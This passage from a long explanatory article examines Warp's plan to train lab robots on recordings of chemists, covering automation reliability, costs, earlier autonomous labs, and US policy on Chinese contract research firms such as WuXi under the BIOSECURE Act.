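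Warp doesn't seem to have said which tasks the robots will try first, how often a robot must succeed before it may work on a customer's molecule, or how it will turn recordings of human hands into movements of a robotic arm. Since it has bought robotic arms, it probably wants them to use much the same vials, flasks and instruments as the chemists. Navin Chaddha of Mayfield, one of Warp's investors, describes its laboratories as "built for increasing automation", according to Kumar. That would make sense if people and robots will share them for years.

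### How a robot learns from a person

Learning from demonstration means training a robot on examples of someone doing a task, instead of programming each movement. Robotics researchers have used it for decades, and Warp's plan appears to be a version of it.

Suppose the task is to take the cap off a vial. A five-second film at 30 frames a second has 150 frames, and the training data pairs each one with the hand's next movement. Training adjusts the model until it can predict that movement from the picture. The robot then takes a picture with its own camera, makes the movement that the model predicts, and repeats this many times a second. After enough varied examples, it should cope with a vial that is slightly to the left of where it was before, which a robot that only moves to fixed coordinates would miss.

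A robot may need little data to learn a single task. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Tony Zhao and colleagues trained cheap pairs of robotic arms on tasks such as opening a small condiment cup and slotting a battery into place. After about ten minutes of demonstrations, the arms succeeded 80% to 90% of the time. That is impressive for so little training, but failing at least one time in ten would be too often for laboratory work.

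Zhao's team also had an easier starting point than Warp. A person moved one pair of robotic arms and a second pair copied them, so the recordings already showed movements that a robot could make. Warp's chemists use their hands, so software has to work out what a gripper should do to get the same effect. Some hand movements have no equivalent, such as holding a vial and unscrewing its cap with one hand, which a two-fingered gripper can't do without a clamp or a second arm. But steering robotic arms is slow, and Warp's chemists can make their recordings while doing work that customers pay for.

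Small errors can also lead to larger ones. If the gripper ends up a few millimeters off, its next picture looks slightly different from anything in the recordings, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Skilled chemists seldom fumble, so film of them contains few examples of how to recover. Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed what became the standard remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). They let a partly trained model act, asked an expert what it should have done in the situations it got into, and trained it on the answers. Warp could do this whenever a chemist steps in to help a robot. It hasn't said that it will, but it would be odd not to use those recordings.

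Warp will also get far more examples of some tasks than of others. Suppose ten chemists in a hypothetical lab each uncap 40 vials a day and clear one blocked filter a month. In a working year, they would produce about 100,000 examples of uncapping vials but only 120 of clearing filters, and no two blockages may look alike. The robots will probably learn the routine work first and leave people with the awkward jobs.

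### What the gloves add

A camera can show a chemist holding a syringe but not how hard they are pressing the plunger. If the plunger suddenly resists, the needle is probably blocked, and pushing harder could spray the contents across the bench. Chemists also feel when a screw cap has caught its thread, or when a spatula has reached the hard lump under a loose powder. Their fingers often block the camera's view of these moments.

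For *Learning the signatures of the human grasp using a scalable tactile glove* (2019), Subramanian Sundaram and colleagues made a knitted glove with 548 pressure sensors and recorded people handling 26 objects. A model could often identify the object, and estimate its weight, from the pressure pattern alone.

A robot needs its own touch sensors to use this kind of data directly. Without them, a model might learn that a chemist stops turning a cap when the pressure rises, but the robot couldn't detect the rise. Warp hasn't said whether its arms have such sensors. The glove readings might still help without them, for example by marking exactly when the hand in a film took hold of something.

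### Why synthesis is hard to automate

The chemistry changes from one analog to the next. In the imagined project described earlier, the same reaction joins a different ring to the same core to make analogs A, B and C. These would be fairly easy for a robot, which could repeat its movements with a different bottle each time.

The second round also has only three molecules, but it would be much harder because each needs its own recipe. Analog D needs a core that never had a methoxy group. For E and F, a chemist would probably start from a core with a bare oxygen in that position and attach something different to each. A common way to add E's two fluorines uses a reagent that gives off carbon dioxide when heated, so the vessel has to let the gas out.

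Software can help choose the recipes. In AIChE's *AI-Powered Lab Automation in Pharma and the Future of Drug Development* (2026), a developer explains that traditional route-planning tools work one step at a time and often don't check whether the whole route suits an automated system. A colleague describes newer tools that use language models to weigh feasibility and the choice of starting materials together, more as a chemist would.

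The materials are also hard to handle. Powders clump, and static makes them cling to the spatula. Many crude products are oils or gums that stick to the glass. Some reagents, such as butyllithium, can catch fire in air, so chemists move them by syringe through a rubber seal under nitrogen. O'Shei argues that handling liquids of different thickness, sensitive reagents and unpredictable yields takes much more flexibility than the pick-and-place work of factory robots.

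Then someone has to purify the product. Chemists usually wash the mixture through a column packed with silica powder, and its ingredients come out at different times. Machines already pump the solvent and collect the liquid in a row of tubes. But a person often chooses the solvent, decides which tubes to keep, and works out what to do if the product won't dissolve or comes out together with an impurity. The autonomous lab at the University of Toronto avoids purification by testing unpurified mixtures, but a company that sells pure samples can't skip this step.

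### Forty manipulations in a row

A synthesis with two reactions could easily take 40 manipulations. For each reaction, someone has to weigh out several ingredients, add solvent, flush out the air, seal and heat the vessel, take a sample, stop the reaction, separate the layers, filter, evaporate and purify. If a robot succeeds at each manipulation 99% of the time, its chance of completing all 40 without a fault is about 67% (0.99^40).

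| Success at each manipulation | Runs without a fault | Runs with a fault, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 25 |
| 99% | 67% | 8 |
| 99.5% | 82% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 1 |

The chemistry can fail even when the robot makes every movement correctly. Enamine, a large supplier whose human chemists make compounds to order, has long quoted a success rate of around 80%. If Warp's recipes worked equally often, a robot that got each movement right 99% of the time would deliver 54% of its orders on the first attempt, and one that got each right 99.9% of the time would deliver 77%.

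The calculation assumes that any fault ruins the run, which is too pessimistic. If a robot picks up a cap badly, notices and tries again, the run can continue. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time and corrects nine out of ten of its own faults finishes as many runs as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Teaching robots to notice their mistakes may therefore be easier than teaching them to make almost none.

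People can rescue many of the rest. Twenty-five syntheses involve 1,000 manipulations, so a robot that gets 99% of them right has about ten faults. If a chemist needs half an hour to fix each one, the repairs take five hours, much less than making 25 analogs by hand. O'Shei is right that a failed run is expensive, but an interrupted one needn't be if somebody is nearby and the material survives the wait. Both conditions may fail at night, which weakens the case for running robots around the clock.

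#### How reliable are learned skills?

General robot models score far below 99% on unfamiliar tasks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists two scores on MolmoSpaces, a robotics benchmark. Physical Intelligence's general model, π0.5, scored 20.5%, and a compressed version from Multiverse Computing scored 30.8%. The benchmark doesn't cover laboratory work, and Warp will train its robots for particular jobs in a particular room, which is much easier. But given these scores, Warp probably can't just buy a general model and use it as is.

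Physical Intelligence reported in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) that letting robots learn from their own attempts, as well as from people, roughly halved their failures on some of the hardest tasks. Halving failures would raise a 99% success rate to 99.5%, and the table shows how much difference that would make. Robots can practice more freely with water and sand than with a customer's last 20 milligrams of material.

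*RoboChemist* (2025) describes a system in which one AI model plans a chemistry experiment and checks each result, while another moves the robot arm. Its average success rate was about 24% higher than the best existing models achieved without such checks. Earlier systems had particular trouble with transparent glassware, because depth cameras detect it poorly. RoboChemist's tasks were short, though, compared with making and purifying a new drug molecule.

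### Machines that have already made molecules

Most automated chemistry uses fixed equipment with pumps, valves and heated vessels, and doesn't need to imitate a hand. In *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system driven by a chemical programming language* (2019), Sebastian Steiner and colleagues in Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow used this kind of equipment to make an antihistamine, an epilepsy drug and sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra. The yields were about as good as a chemist would get by hand.

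The same year, a group at MIT combined route-planning software with a robotic arm that plugged reaction modules together. The system made 15 drugs or similar molecules. MIT News' *Guided by AI, robotic platform automates molecule manufacture* presented it as a step toward freeing chemists from time-consuming work. But chemists probably still supplied most of the skill. According to The Robot Report, they had to review the software's routes and complete the recipes, and sometimes did experiments first to adjust the concentrations and temperatures.

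Both machines made molecules that chemists already knew how to make. An analog in lead optimization is usually new, so nobody has a tested recipe for it, and the team may want only a few milligrams before it moves on. Automation costs more per molecule when each procedure is used for only a few molecules. Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to set up a machine for a new procedure. The setup costs $8 per molecule if the machine uses the procedure for 500 analogs, and more than $1,300 if it uses it for three.

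A robot at the University of Liverpool shows how well machines do when the procedure stays the same. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a one-armed, wheeled robot that used ordinary laboratory instruments to look for mixtures that release hydrogen from water under light. It did 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. Every experiment followed the same steps with different amounts of the ingredients, and the robot never had to purify anything.

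More recently, machines have found new chemistry by trying many conditions. *Chemical Robots Find Hidden Reactivity in a Century-Old Reaction* (Nandi, 2026) reports that robots mapped the Biginelli reaction and found an unexpected transformation. Chemists have used this reaction for more than a hundred years, so the finding shows the value of tedious, thorough work.

#### The dispute over the A-Lab

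The best-known dispute about an autonomous lab was over what the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had made. Its robots mixed and heated powders to produce new inorganic materials, while software chose the recipes and identified the products from their X-ray patterns. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), by Nathan Szymanski and colleagues, reported success with 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

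Josh Leeman and colleagues examined the A-Lab's X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made a known material whose atoms were less ordered than the prediction assumed. The robots had mixed and heated powders well enough. The critics' main objection was that the analysis couldn't support the claims.

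Organic chemists have better ways to identify what they have made, but the same kind of mistake is still possible. Analogs A, B and C in the imagined project contain exactly the same atoms, so a mass spectrometer measures the same weight for all three. If a robot picked up the wrong bottle and made C instead of B, the sample would pass that check and the team would drop B, its best molecule.

Nuclear magnetic resonance, which detects how the atoms are connected, would usually show the difference. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (2024), by Tianwei Dai and colleagues, describes a later system at Liverpool that used both methods. Robots carried samples from a synthesis machine to the two instruments, and software used both results to decide which reactions to take further.

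### Choosing chemistry that suits the machine

Several companies avoid some of these problems by limiting what their machines make. XtalPi advertises up to 600 molecules a week, but it uses AI to filter out difficult starting materials first so that more of its syntheses succeed. This may suit a customer who wants a varied collection of compounds. It's much less useful in lead optimization if the molecule the chemists need to test is a difficult one to make.

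Excelsior, which raised $95 million, wants to standardize the chemistry itself. Drug Discovery News says its approach builds on published work in which machines repeatedly formed the same type of bond between carbon atoms and AI learned directly from the results. If chemists could build most drug molecules from ready-made pieces with a few standard reactions, robots wouldn't need the flexibility of a human hand. A good standard procedure can also raise yields. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (2022), Nicholas Angello and colleagues used robots and machine learning to find conditions that roughly doubled the average yield of a widely used reaction across a varied set of molecules.

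Norrsken VC says Onepot's AI model, Phil, learned from the published literature and Onepot's own experiments, and can identify unwanted by-products and design a new experiment in response. It also says Phil runs more reactions in a month than a typical student does during a PhD, but gives no figure for how many succeed. Daniil Boiko, a co-founder of Onepot, had already helped connect GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and in 2023 the model planned and ran two common reactions. He argues that small-molecule synthesis "needed to be rebuilt from the ground up in the United States", as quoted in *Onepot AI raises $13M to help make chemical drug creation easier*.

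Cronin also started a company, Chemify, to sell molecules made by his machines. In *Turning molecule making into a digital workflow*, he told Pharma Manufacturing that a group of chemistry startups had appeared between about 2019 and 2021, "all characterized by huge capital investment in robots". He said everyone assumed then that chemistry would be easy to automate. Warp is spending on robots in much the same way, a few years later and with better AI.

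### Renting a laboratory over the internet

Companies have tried to sell automated laboratory work before. In a cloud lab, a customer sends instructions over the internet, and the company's machines carry them out. Transcriptic, founded in 2012, was one of the first. It merged with another company in 2019 to become Strateos, and worked with Eli Lilly on a robotic laboratory in San Diego that could design, make and test drug molecules under remote control. Lilly put about $90 million into the project, and the laboratory opened in 2020. Strateos seems to have stopped renting out its laboratories since then and turned to software.

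Emerald Cloud Lab lasted longer, and Carnegie Mellon University agreed in 2021 to spend $40 million on a laboratory that uses its system. But cloud labs remain a small part of research. Scientists often change an experiment halfway through, and writing complete instructions for a machine can take longer than doing a small experiment by hand.

Warp avoids this difficulty because, like an ordinary CRO, it works out the recipe itself. Chemify does the same. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 312*, Cronin compared Chemify to Amazon's cloud computing business, with chemical robots in the warehouse instead of disks, and said that keeping everything in-house makes it safer and more reliable.

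The most expensive failure was Zymergen, which used robots to engineer microbes. It went public in 2021, valued at about $3 billion, and a few months later warned that its first product would bring in almost no money. Ginkgo Bioworks bought it the next year for about $300 million. Ginkgo kept using the robots, which weren't the main problem.

### Ginkgo and Medra

Ginkgo puts each laboratory instrument on a cart with its own robotic arm, which loads and unloads the instrument. A track carries sample plates between carts, and staff can add or rearrange carts when the work changes. Zymergen designed this system, and GPT-5's protein experiment ran on it.

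Jason Kelly told Sequoia Capital that the hard part of laboratory automation is "high-mix, low-volume" work, meaning many different procedures that each run only a few times. Lead optimization is an extreme case. At the time, about 50 Ginkgo scientists were using more than 50 robots for their own research, so the company's engineers heard quickly about anything that didn't work. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, Riddle (2026) quotes co-founder Reshma Shetty on how strange it was to read a laboratory notebook entry written by an AI model.

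Medra, in San Francisco, is closer to Warp's idea of robots that use equipment made for people. It opened a 38,000-square-foot building with about a hundred general-purpose arms from a company that also supplies Toyota's factories. Cameras near the grippers and on the benches let the arms use instruments that weren't built for robots. According to Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab*, only about 5% of the instruments on a scientist's bench can be automated in the conventional way. Medra's founder, Michelle Lee, thinks her system could raise the share of biotech tasks that are automated from 5% to 75%.

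Lee first tried to sell a standard automated box for growing cells, but every laboratory wanted the work done differently, and she ended the trials in 2024. Medra now sets up its robot arms for each customer and tests the layout in a simulation first. More than 85% of new customers ask for something the company has never done before. When the building opened, Medra had 45 employees, up from 15 the previous November, and five customers had booked experiments.

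Medra used careful records to help a customer whose antibodies weren't sticking to their target at all. Its AI narrowed the cause to two possibilities, designed a test and suggested shaking the mixture partway through. The share that stuck rose from zero to more than 70%. This example comes from Lee, who had reason to choose a favorable one.

Medra does biology, where most of the work is moving watery liquids between plates. Even there, people still have to unpack and load supplies, and the system can't tell colorless liquids apart. Most liquids in a chemistry laboratory are colorless too. Barcodes on the bottles would help, but not with an unlabeled flask or two clear layers that a chemist has to separate.

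Medra divides the data much as CRO contracts often do. Customers own their results, while Medra keeps what it learns about the process, such as the best angle for a pipette or how long to shake a tube.

Lila Sciences has instead designed a laboratory for machines from the start. Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* (2026) describes sample plates floating along tracks between instruments, and AI models that control Windows 95 systems by reading the screen. The idea is a dark warehouse that runs experiments day and night. A building like this should be faster than one full of robot arms, but it is harder to change when a customer wants something unusual.

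### Is it worth recording people?

Medra's robot arms record their own actions. Those recordings need no translation from a hand to a gripper, but they only cover tasks the robots can already attempt. Warp's recordings will cover the whole job from the first week, including the parts no robot can do yet. They should also capture habits chemists never write down, such as how slowly to add a reagent when the flask starts to feel warm, assuming the glove can sense the heat.

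Warp isn't alone in this. Transfyr, a startup whose launch announcement named Weil, is also trying to record the practical skills of scientists.

The best argument for doing so is that robots have little data to learn from. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that they lack the vast experience that language models get from text, and that engineers still have to put together the vision, grasping and recovery systems for each new use. The internet has very little video of people doing tasks like purifying an unknown gum, with the pressure on each finger recorded.

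General robot models could make Warp's recordings either more valuable or less valuable. Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* that Google DeepMind is working on a single model that can control many kinds of robot. If that works, Warp could use its recordings to teach such a model chemistry. But a competitor could start with the same model and might need only a few hours of film to catch up.

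Warp may also be wrong to copy the way chemists work. Chemists work as they do partly because they have two hands, get tired and can only work so many hours a day. A machine can dispense a liquid more accurately with a pump than by imitating a human wrist. I expect Warp to end up using fixed machines for dispensing, heating and purification wherever it can, and robotic arms for the jobs in between.

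### Could robots become cheaper than chemists?

A robot arm that laboratories often use costs around $30,000, far less than a year of a chemist's time. Most of the cost of using these arms comes from installing them, keeping them running and paying people to watch them.

This rough comparison uses invented figures. A US chemist costs $250,000 a year, excluding the chemicals and instruments that a robot would also need. A robotic station costs $200,000 to buy and install, lasts five years and needs $20,000 of upkeep a year, for a total of $60,000 a year. Suppose the station works more slowly than the chemist but for longer hours, so that it attempts as many syntheses, and that Warp has to repeat any run with a fault. The table shows what it would cost to match the chemist's yearly output.

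| Stations per supervising chemist | Runs without a fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | $90,000 |
| 10 | 67% | $125,000 |
| 2 | 96% | $195,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $275,000 |

When one person supervises ten stations, the robots are much cheaper than the chemist even if a third of the runs fail, but at the same failure rate they cost more than the chemist when one person supervises only two. So the number of stations each person can supervise matters more here than the number of perfect runs, although the two are connected because unreliable robots need more supervision.

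The table leaves out the cost of the engineers who build and improve the system. Twenty of them at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year. Spread over 100 stations, that adds $80,000 to each, and the well-supervised robots still cost less than the chemist. With only 20 stations, it adds $400,000 to each, and all the robots in the table cost far more than the chemist. Warp therefore needs a lot of customer work before its robots can pay for themselves, and it will have to win much of that work while relying on human chemists to do it.

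The cost should fall over time. Once one arm has learned to clear a blocked filter, Warp can copy the skill to all the others in minutes, whereas each new chemist has to learn it. AI models are improving quickly, and better planning would mean fewer failed recipes. Robots also record each run in full, and that record has some value even when the synthesis fails.

But Warp's competitors can automate too. A CRO that already has hundreds of chemists could buy machines for the easiest steps, such as weighing and purification, and get much of the saving without teaching a robot to do everything else. O'Shei thinks Warp's success depends mainly on whether its machines can do reliable multi-step synthesis at a price that competes with chemists overseas, who cost much less than $250,000 a year.

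Investors are also funding easier kinds of automation. *Multiply Labs raises $75M to optimize pharmaceutical manufacturing with robots* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a company that uses robots to manufacture medicines, which involves repeating the same process. Robots will probably become cheaper than people there first. In lead optimization, early savings will most likely come from batches like A, B and C, which share a route, while chemists continue to make molecules like E by hand.

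## Chinese contract laboratories and the case for moving the work to the United States

As long as people do most of Warp's chemistry, the company has to compete with laboratories in China that charge much less. Weil also started the company because he thinks the United States depends too heavily on those laboratories. New US restrictions have given some drugmakers a practical reason to look for laboratories outside China.

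### How US drugmakers came to rely on WuXi AppTec

Ge Li, a chemist who had worked in US biotechnology, founded WuXi AppTec in 2000. It is the best-known Chinese contract research organization. China had plenty of well-trained chemists on low wages, and scientists returning from American companies knew what drugmakers expected. Clients typically began with routine orders and sent harder work once they trusted the results.

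WuXi now has more than 4,000 customers, over 1,000 of them in the United States, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a lawsuit described below. US customers provided about 70% of its revenue in 2025. With annual revenue of $6.7 billion, their share is roughly $4.7 billion, or 22 times the total Warp has raised. WuXi employs only about 450 people in the US, so most of this work must happen abroad.

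CROs rarely publish their prices. As a rough guide, suppose a full-time chemist costs the client $90,000 a year in China and $250,000 in the US, and makes two analogs a week. Five chemists would then make 500 analogs in 50 weeks, for $450,000 in China or $1.25 million in the US, a difference of $800,000. A small biotech company with expenses of $2 million a month spends that much in 12 days, so it should be willing to pay the US price if a US laboratory could finish two weeks sooner. A large drugmaker that hires 500 outside chemists would pay an extra $80 million a year, so the price difference would matter much more to it.

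But the Chinese firms are often faster too, as Stanciuc notes. A CRO with thousands of chemists can put ten more on a project at short notice, and it probably has the common ingredients in stock. WuXi has reported making more than 400,000 new compounds a year for customers.

It can also handle a molecule from the first tests to large-scale manufacturing, so the client doesn't have to teach the process to a new supplier. As of 2024, WuXi was making much of the active ingredient in Eli Lilly's obesity drug Zepbound, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Names WuXi AppTec on Chinese Military List* (2026).

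#### The 2024 survey

The usual evidence for how widely biotech companies use Chinese contractors comes from a May 2024 survey by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a US trade group. Nexithon Technologies, citing Reuters, says 74% of 124 biotech companies had contracts with Chinese providers of preclinical and clinical services. Other accounts give 79%, which FLCube's *BIO Survey Highlights Extensive Dependence on Chinese CDMOs in Life Sciences* describes as the share with at least one contract or product that relied on a Chinese contract development and manufacturing organization (CDMO), a company that develops and makes drugs for others. The two figures probably come from different questions, though ChinaBio Today's *BIO Survey* (2024) also uses 74% for CDMOs.

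Either figure shows that many companies used Chinese suppliers, but not how much work those suppliers did. A company with one small order counts the same as one that sends all its chemistry to Shanghai, and FLCube reports that only about 9% of the companies had 25 or more such contracts. Most of the companies had fewer than 250 employees, so the survey represents small biotech companies better than large drugmakers.

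### What the BIOSECURE Act forbids

President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as Section 851 of the annual defense bill, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). It concerns "biotechnology companies of concern", and the court's opinion sets out its main bans. Once they take effect, federal agencies may not:

- buy biotechnology equipment or services from a listed company
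- make a contract with anyone who uses that company's equipment or services to carry out the contract
- spend grant or loan money on them

A drugmaker can therefore still use its own money to hire a listed company. The act has no exception for early research, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in its *BIOSECURE Act Update*, so a biotech company that makes its analogs with a federal grant would have to hire an unlisted company. But companies pay for most lead optimization themselves.

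Manufacturing is probably more exposed to the Act. If a company sells a medicine to a federal agency and WuXi makes the ingredient, the company is arguably using WuXi to carry out the contract. The same argument is weak for analogs that WuXi made ten years earlier. The Act therefore seems to put less pressure on the work Warp wants than on manufacturing, which Warp doesn't do.

Earlier versions named five Chinese companies, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The final one names none. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must publish the list, and it can add a company in two ways:

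- The company is already on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the Section 1260H list, and OMB finds that it is involved in biotechnology.
- OMB finds that the company is involved in biotechnology, is controlled by or acts for a foreign adversary's government, and is a risk to national security. This doesn't require a place on the Pentagon's list.

Greenberg Traurig gives the latest dates for each step:

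| Latest date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | OMB publishes its first list |
| June 2027 | OMB issues guidance on applying the bans |
| June 2028 | Officials revise the federal purchasing rules |
| August or September 2028 | The bans take effect |
| Mid-2033 | Protection for older contracts ends |

That protection gives agencies five more years under contracts made before the bans take effect. It doesn't apply to companies that were already on the Pentagon's list when the Act became law, such as the gene-sequencing company BGI.

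A separate defense rule with earlier deadlines has barred the Pentagon since 30 June 2026 from contracting with companies on its own list. A year later, the ban will extend to anything that includes those companies' goods or services.

### The Pentagon's case against WuXi

The Pentagon put WuXi on its list on 8 June 2026 and published the official notice two days later (U.S. Department of Defense, 2026). Its public justification was a single sentence claiming that a Chinese government body indirectly owned WuXi, and that WuXi had indirect ties to China's army and to the agency that oversees its defense research.

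WuXi sued on 11 June. In its complaint, WuXi AppTec (2026) argued that officials had told Congress of their plan weeks before they met the company to hear its side, and called the decision "a judgment manifestly unencumbered by any facts". On 7 August Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing while the case continued. His opinion goes through the evidence in an internal Pentagon report, and it is surprisingly poor:

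- **Ownership.** The report claimed that a fund belonging to a state-owned aviation company held 5.32% of WuXi. Its sources actually said that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that the shares were worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.
- **Defense research.** The report claimed that WuXi had run drug studies with five universities under the defense research agency. The source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory, while other organizations, mostly global drug companies, had applied to run the studies. The University of Michigan was the applicant for a similar study, so by the Pentagon's logic, Boasberg pointed out, it would be a Chinese military company too.
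- **The army.** This rested on one study at an army hospital. The applicant was the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, and WuXi was again only a laboratory.

Boasberg found that the Pentagon had probably acted unlawfully because it had misread its sources. He did not rule that WuXi has no military ties, and he left the Pentagon free to try again with better evidence. The Pentagon had not claimed to have any classified intelligence that would fill the gaps in its evidence.

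On 9 November the Pentagon took WuXi off the list "without prejudice to relisting the entity on additional or supplementary grounds", according to the notice quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, 2026). The August order was only preliminary (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*, 2026), and there is no report of a final judgment.

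OMB's first list is due on 18 December, and it doesn't seem to have been published early. Boasberg's order doesn't bind OMB, so OMB could include WuXi by making its own finding.

### Has the work left China?

Very little of this work seems to have left China so far. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy L.E.K., around 50% to 60% of US drugmakers said they probably wouldn't work with Chinese firms on contract research, manufacturing or clinical development in the next three years, according to Fierce Pharma's *BIOSECURE Act hurts US biopharma industry's confidence in Chinese partners*. But Bloomberg's *U.S. Firms Delay Cutting China Ties Ahead of Biosecure Act* (2024) reported another survey from that summer, in which one in four companies expected to break ties and hardly any had started.

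WuXi's sales since then suggest that most customers, including US drugmakers, stayed. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 45.54 billion yuan (roughly $6.5 billion), up 38.6% from a year earlier. EconoTimes also reports that chemistry sales grew by 51.5%, that unfilled orders increased and that WuXi raised its forecast for the year. It is still unclear whether customers stayed for lead optimization, because WuXi's chemistry business includes large-scale manufacturing, and growth there could hide a fall in orders for analogs.

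WuXi lost some work because of the Pentagon's listing. One US customer paused all its dealings with the company, two ended or moved programs to protect government funding, and another refused to give WuXi a new program although WuXi's price was competitive. One supplier stopped its shipments. The losses in the court record came to millions of dollars a year, which is small for a company of WuXi's size, but they built up within weeks, two years before any BIOSECURE ban was likely to begin. This evidence came from WuXi, which needed to show serious harm to win the court order.

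The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that many of these customers won't come back. Moving a drug program can mean validating the manufacturing process again, transferring the test methods and sending new documents to regulators. Analogs are much easier to move, since a team can send its next batch of 25 to another laboratory. So lead optimization could leave China faster than manufacturing, but it could also return as soon as the other laboratory disappoints.

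After the listing, analysts expected WuXi and its Chinese competitors to keep most of their business because of their lower costs (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist*, South China Morning Post). WuXi's later results suggest the analysts were right, at least through September.

### Could the US lose its drug industry?

Weil warns that the US could lose its drug industry to China, as it lost solar panels and drones. American engineers built the first practical solar cell in 1954, and Chinese companies now make more than 80% of the world's panels. The Chinese company DJI has most of the consumer drone market. In both industries, Chinese manufacturers grew so large and charged so little that most US competitors gave up.

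Something similar may be happening with the invention of new drugs. In testimony to a US commission on China, Groenewegen Lau (2025) reported that deals by Western companies to license Chinese drugs were worth a record $41.5 billion in 2024, up 66% in a year. Large drugmakers were getting 28% of their new drugs from China. The dollar figure is probably inflated, because such deals usually include payments due only if the drug succeeds.

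The comparison with solar panels has limits. A buyer can replace one panel with a cheaper one, but a patent keeps copies of a drug off the market for years. Human trials also account for much of the cost of a new drug, and the companies that license Chinese drugs often run the later trials and sell the medicine in the US. The US could therefore lose much of the inventing, a serious loss for American chemists and small biotech companies, while its large drugmakers continued to do well.

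Bringing lead optimization back to the United States would probably help a little. Chemists learn their trade partly by making analogs, and a country that sends all of that work abroad may eventually have too few experienced people to start new drug companies. Warp, however, wants robots to do more and more of the work. If it succeeds, the equipment and the data will be in California, but young chemists will have fewer jobs in which to learn.

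Contract laboratories also explain only part of China's rise. Groenewegen Lau told the commission that decades of state support for biotechnology began to produce results after 2016, when China made it easier for foreign drugmakers to enter and adopted international standards for trials. A laboratory in South San Francisco doesn't change those policies, but it might help American startups compete if it makes their work faster or cheaper.

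### Security and secrets

After Boasberg's ruling, the public evidence that WuXi helps China's military is very weak. The concern about customers' secrets is more reasonable. In March 2024 Reuters reported that US intelligence officials had told senators that WuXi had passed a US client's intellectual property to the Chinese authorities without consent. WuXi said it was not aware of any unauthorized transfer, and the officials' evidence has never become public.

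WuXi told customers that in 2025 it had passed more than 50 inspections by regulators and "hundreds of customer audits" with no critical findings, according to Fierce Pharma's *WuXi AppTec lands on Pentagon blacklist, facing Biosecure ban*. Most of its revenue also depends on the trust of US clients, which gives it a reason to behave. But an audit can't show what a government might demand in secret, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. If a client's data reached a rival this way, the client might see the rival start work on a similar molecule and never find out why.

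The danger is greatest during lead optimization because a stolen structure is most useful before the patent application becomes public, about 18 months after filing.

Clients can reduce the risk without leaving China. In the imagined project above, the company could order the core from a Chinese CRO, attach the rings in the US and do all its potency tests there. The CRO would then never see the finished analogs or learn which worked. The client would have to do more of the work itself, and a company with no laboratory would need a second contractor.

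A new US ban or a Chinese export restriction could also stop trade suddenly. A lead optimization project would be delayed by a few months and lose some samples. The consequences would be much more serious for a medicine whose ingredient comes from China, because patients might run out.

While Congress was debating the bill, BioCentury's *Anti-China bills portend massive blow to biotech* (2024) reported that the great majority of biotech companies, as customers, expected setbacks to their drug programs, but that opinion was split on whether the bill's aims were sensible. The companies' main worry was whether anyone could replace the manufacturing capacity.

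### Who else could do the work?

Replacing WuXi's analog work would take far more chemists than Warp has. If 70% of the roughly 8,000 new compounds WuXi makes each week are for US customers, and one chemist makes two a week, the US would need about 2,800 chemists, or 140 times Warp's staff at launch. This estimate is probably too high, since many of those compounds are likely to be simpler than a typical analog, but even a tenth of that number would be a big increase for the small US firms that do this work now.

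India is the most likely alternative. Companies such as Syngene, Aragen and Sai Life Sciences already employ thousands of scientists, charge prices close to China's, and have long experience with US and European clients. European firms also have some capacity. L.E.K. Consulting reported that Germany's Evotec was among the companies getting more inquiries because of the BIOSECURE bill, but Western European chemists are expensive, so Evotec is unlikely to win customers on price.

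None of these companies could take on all the work at once. In the BIO survey, 85% of respondents thought that changing suppliers for preclinical and clinical work would take at least six months, and some companies thought replacing their Chinese partners could take up to eight years. The longest estimates presumably concern manufacturing.

The BIOSECURE Act's restrictions depend on who runs a laboratory, not where it is, so they don't favor American laboratories over Indian ones. WuXi is spending about $600 million on a factory in Delaware, and if OMB listed the company, the ban would cover its work there too. A customer could comply fully by moving its chemistry from Shanghai to Hyderabad. The Act may well move work away from Chinese companies without bringing much of it to the United States.

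### If the restrictions tighten or lapse

US policy on Chinese biotechnology has become stricter this autumn. On 22 October, the day Warp launched, the Treasury proposed limits on US investment in the sector, but not on the licensing deals through which large drugmakers buy Chinese drugs (Liu, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, 2026). Six days later, the US banned imports from BGI and its affiliates over alleged forced labor (ABC News, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*, 2026). Neither step stops a drugmaker from paying WuXi to make analogs.

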